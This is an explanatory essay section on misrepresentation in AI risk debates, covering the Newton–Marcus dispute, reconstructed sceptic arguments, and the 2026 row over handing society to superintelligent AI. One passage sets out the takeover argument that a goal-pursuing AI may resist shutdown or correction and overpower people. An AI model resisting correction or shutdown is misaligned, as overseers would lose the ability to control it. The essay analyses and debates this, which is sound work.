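Some people worry that AI could do enormous harm or even wipe out humanity, and others think the worriers exaggerate its abilities or dangers. Each side has accused the other of attacking views that nobody holds. In most of the cases in this section, somebody did hold some version of the view, though often not the person it was attributed to.

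### The camp that thinks AI is "fake and sucks"

In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton divided critics of AI into two camps in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, an article in his newsletter, Platformer. He wrote that critics outside the industry hold that AI "is fake and sucks", while those who build or study it tend to think it is "real and dangerous". Newton shares the second view.

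According to Newton, the first camp believes that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can't lead to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) because they only make predictions and don't understand concepts. The camp also believes that enlarging the models brings smaller and smaller gains, that these limits are permanent, and that the companies will probably never earn back their investment. Newton concluded that these beliefs imply something the camp rarely states, that superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon, "if ever", and that language models will fade as NFTs did, the digital collectibles of an earlier craze. He had come to associate this view with Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus of psychology at New York University.

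In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus called this a "strawman" and quoted Catherine Flick, another professor, who had said the same. In a later post he quoted the AI researcher Abeba Birhane, who had called it one too. None of the three used the term "hollow man". Because Newton named Marcus, readers can compare the two men's words, as A. J. P. Taylor did with Trevor-Roper's. In the first row, AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can.

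| The view Newton described | Marcus's position |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon, "if ever" | He had just told Newton by email that "we will get to AGI", though it would take new ideas |
| Language models will soon go the way of NFTs | He had said that AI "will soon flame out", but he expects language models to survive as one tool among many |
| AI is fake | He uses speech recognition and GPS navigation almost every day |
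| AI sucks | He thinks language models are "wildly overrated" but can't recall saying that they "suck" |

Newton had some grounds for the comparison with NFTs but none for "if ever", since he reports in the same essay that Marcus expects powerful AI to arrive by some other route. He conceded that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly", but added that Marcus's arguments are useful to people who believe it. Marcus complained that this made him answer for a view held by "unnamed people". The essay's account of Marcus is a straw man, although Newton called him worth reading and agreed with him about regulation.

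The unnamed critics in Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" camp might still have been a hollow man. Ongweso (2024), in *The phony comforts of the AI industry's useful idiots*, pointed out that Newton had named only one critic in the camp, Marcus. But Karpf, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, admitted that anyone who searched his social media posts could surely find him saying some version of the slogan, probably while laughing at a headline.

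Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, objected to judging sceptics by their "most-glib retorts". His serious view is that AI is dangerous because it doesn't work as advertised. He compared it to ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire and alerts the police. Police departments spent millions on it, and a 2024 audit found that it wasted New York officers' time. Marcus made a similar point when he wrote that an AI with no grasp of facts can still produce propaganda. Newton's choice between "fake" and "dangerous" excludes this argument. He therefore attacked a weak man when he wrote about the wider camp, because he treated a joke that some sceptics do make as their best argument.

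Karpf allowed that Newton had reason to be frustrated with sceptics who wouldn't admit how fast the technology was improving. Even if Newton was right about that, he could still have misreported their views. Marcus went too far in the other direction when he wrote, in his second reply, *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, that none of the sceptics had ever said there were no gains at all. He could not have checked this for everyone the term covers, since the educator Benjamin Riley, in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, divided sceptics into at least nine groups.

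### Reconstructing the sceptics' arguments

A critic can avoid some of Newton's trouble by starting from what named sceptics have said. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) does this with three arguments against worrying that AI will cause human extinction. The first is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. The paper cites an editorial in *Nature*, the philosopher David Thorstad and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, among others, before setting the argument out in numbered premises.

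One premise is that talk of extinction increases investment in AI. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence for this and thought ChatGPT explained the investment better. But they say explicitly that they don't attribute any premise to the people they cite, and that they quote them only to show where the reconstruction came from. So refuting the premise doesn't refute Gebru, who may never have held it.

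This matters more for their second argument, that guarding against human failings such as recklessness and malice would be enough. The remarks they cite mostly concern which dangers are more likely or more urgent, and they summarise these remarks as a claim about current and near-future AI. But their first premise is not limited to such AI, and it makes human frailty necessary for *any* threat that AI poses to human existence. They reply that it may not be necessary in every case. Someone who thinks misuse is the likelier danger can accept that reply without changing their view.

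The paper's other objection does apply to the people it cites. Even if there is good reason to guard against human failings, it doesn't follow that research on a superintelligent AI escaping control is a waste of money. The criticism is fair on the whole, but one premise looks like a straw man, and readers can spot the problem because the paper describes the original remarks a page earlier.

Some sceptical arguments sound too silly for anyone to have made. In 2024, a Twitter thread cited old fears about coffee as a reason not to fear AI. Somebody made that argument, so mocking it isn't attacking a hollow man, but presenting it as the best sceptical case would be a weak man. People who worry about AI have used a similar argument. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of nuclear power less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the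 chain reaction. A single false alarm or failed prediction proves little, except to someone who claims to be certain.

### Machines that come alive

In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen answered the fear that AI will come alive and want to kill us. He argued that AI is a machine, not a living thing, and doesn't want anything.

Researchers had by then been arguing for years that AI might kill everyone, but they didn't say that it would come alive. Swoboda and colleagues trace their argument to works such as Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and Russell's 2019 book on controlling AI. The argument starts from the difficulty of telling a machine exactly what we want. King Midas had a similar problem when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. An AI can pursue any goal better if it keeps running and acquires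 more resources, so it may resist anyone who tries to switch it off or correct it. If it is also far more capable than people, it will probably succeed.

Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) make much the same case in *The Problem*, on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects superintelligence to cause extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. They argue that superintelligent systems are very likely to pursue goals, and very likely the wrong ones.

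"Come alive" is a straw man because it distorts an argument that real people make. Andreessen's claim that AI doesn't want anything is closer to a real disagreement, since the argument does depend on machines pursuing goals. Whether pursuing a goal counts as wanting something is partly a question of what "want" means, like the dispute in Lewiński's example over what counts as a "book".

The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar slip in 2019. Swoboda and colleagues quote him imagining a "Doomsday Computer" that is malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof, and advising people not to build one. Nobody in the Midas story is malevolent. But the advice applies equally to a machine that means no harm, and some people who worry about AI agree with it. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz can find no better plan than not building superintelligent AI.

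In the autumn of 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate. Pinker answered with an open letter in which he denied having made personal attacks and gave his reasons for thinking AI might not be so dangerous. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that Pinker's public writing on the subject had been "dishonorable". Because they named each other, each could quote the other and correct any misreading. This ruled out a hollow man, though either could still have attacked a straw man.

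### Handing decisions to superintelligent AI

In November 2026, the heads of several AI companies argued for human control without saying whom they disagreed with. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that he wanted people to have "the agency over the future".

Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios on 25 November that these remarks, which had not named an opponent, were directed at a common view inside Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. She reported that they were also directed at what some people saw as the worldview of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The headline on Axios was "AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will". Amodei answered the same day that he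 did not believe in surrendering free will to AI, and that it was "absurd to suggest that I do".

The dispute ran together at least four claims:

- People should surrender their free will to AI.
- People should let a superintelligent AI run society.
- AI will end up running society, whether or not that is a good thing.
- AI should make certain decisions once it makes them better than people do.

Mills quotes nobody who says that people should surrender their free will. She reports critics' argument that giving up some decision-making power would put us on a slippery slope to losing our free will. The critics are predicting the consequences of a view, as people do when they claim that libertarian policies would produce another Somalia, but Axios's headline made the predicted consequence look like the view itself. Attributing that view to Amodei would be a straw man, because it exaggerates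 things he did say.

Wang and Altman were not attacking a hollow man, because Scott Alexander has supported the idea of letting a superintelligent AI run society. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an essay in which he imagines a godlike AI that people have satisfied themselves is fully aligned, meaning roughly that it wants what is good for us. He would rather "let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Altman went on to call a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and people who want to keep control of their own future can fairly make that objection to Alexander, no matter how good the AI is.

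It is harder to say how many people at Anthropic agree with him. Mills reports a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She attributes this to people familiar with internal discussions but doesn't name or quote any employee who holds the view. Her report is still better evidence than an unsourced "some say", because she spoke to the sources and Axios is accountable for the story. But readers can't compare the employees' own words with Wang's to check whether he described their view fairly.

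In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of people working on AI safety support a handover. Teslo wrote the essay three weeks after moving to San Francisco. A survey would be a better guide to how many people in the field hold this view.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard in October that the industry had reached a "silent consensus" that machines would replace humans as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people agree because they think this is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Ball published a version of the lecture the following month as *The Silent Consensus*.

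At least one person fits Ball's description. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that rule by AI was "not my preferred outcome", but that he could see no other option once superintelligence existed. Describing him as a supporter of handover would be a straw man. So Ball's claim isn't a hollow man, but the extent of a "silent" consensus is hard to test, because a critic who finds no quotations can't tell whether few people hold the view or many hold it quietly.

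Amodei has openly favoured letting AI make certain decisions. Mills reports that Amodei told the *New York Times* in February that "we really want to turn it over" when lives or safety are at stake. He has also said that there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they decide worse. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) writes that Amodei, replying to Axios, distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it carry out a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Someone can support letting AI carry out such tasks without supporting letting it govern.

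An earlier passage, in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, fits this distinction less well. It describes a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people, which sounds more like governing than driving. But he offered this as one possibility and added that the AI systems' judgements could derive from human values, so the passage doesn't show that he endorsed the idea.

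The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's reply did not address his previous remarks on the topic. He did point to essays and interviews in which he had called for democratic oversight of AI, and Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that no careful reader could reasonably have drawn Axios's conclusion. Williams thinks a careful reader could, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. But their statements commit them, not Amodei, and people can disown what their words merely suggest. To show that Amodei's denial is insincere, Williams would need evidence of what Amodei really thinks.

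Mowshowitz thinks that most AI companies know a handover is unwanted but have no better plan for what happens after they build superintelligence. Amodei would have to answer this criticism even if he sincerely rejects a handover.

Amodei's denial rebuts the claim about free will but not much of the rest of Mills's story, since Amodei does want AI to make some important decisions. He also made a vague attack himself. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he accused rival executives of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" and "AI should be just a tool" without changing their products. The first slogan obviously fits Altman, who had talked about agency, but neither Mills nor Castro identifies an executive who said that AI should be just a tool. Castro observes that Altman's comments resemble Amodei's own stated position.

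### Why AI debate invites the move and false charges of it

Labels such as "doomer" and "skeptic" cover people who disagree with each other. Some people who fear extinction expect an AI to escape human control, and others expect terrorists to use AI to make biological weapons. Riley's nine groups of sceptics include "technical sceptics", who think AI's abilities are worth trying to understand. The programmer Simon Willison, whom Riley lists as an example, wrote in 2024 that the description sounded right. Someone who fits that description is unlikely to think AI is fake, as other sceptics do. When someone attacks "the skeptics" for a view that one of them has defended at length, another can truthfully say "I never said that".

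Many real views about AI also sound invented. Teslo cites an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis which proposes that humanity's purpose may be to create its successors, and that "man evolved to mine the silicon". It is therefore wrong to say that nobody would welcome machines replacing humans. Teslo adds that the position doesn't seem popular, so a critic who claimed that AI developers generally hold it would be attacking a weak man.

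Much of the evidence comes from people whom readers can't identify, such as employees of AI companies who talk to reporters anonymously and people who argue about AI under pseudonyms on social media. An anonymous post seldom shows whether its author meant it or speaks for anyone else. Even a signed post can mislead, as Karpf's jokes about AI show.

People also change their minds. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, who had run Google for a decade, dismissed the idea that AI could wipe out humanity, asking whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. By 2023, Swoboda and colleagues note, he was warning that AI did pose an existential risk, mainly because people might misuse it. A critic who attributed the 2016 view to him today would be misreporting him, but it would also be wrong to reply that he never held it.
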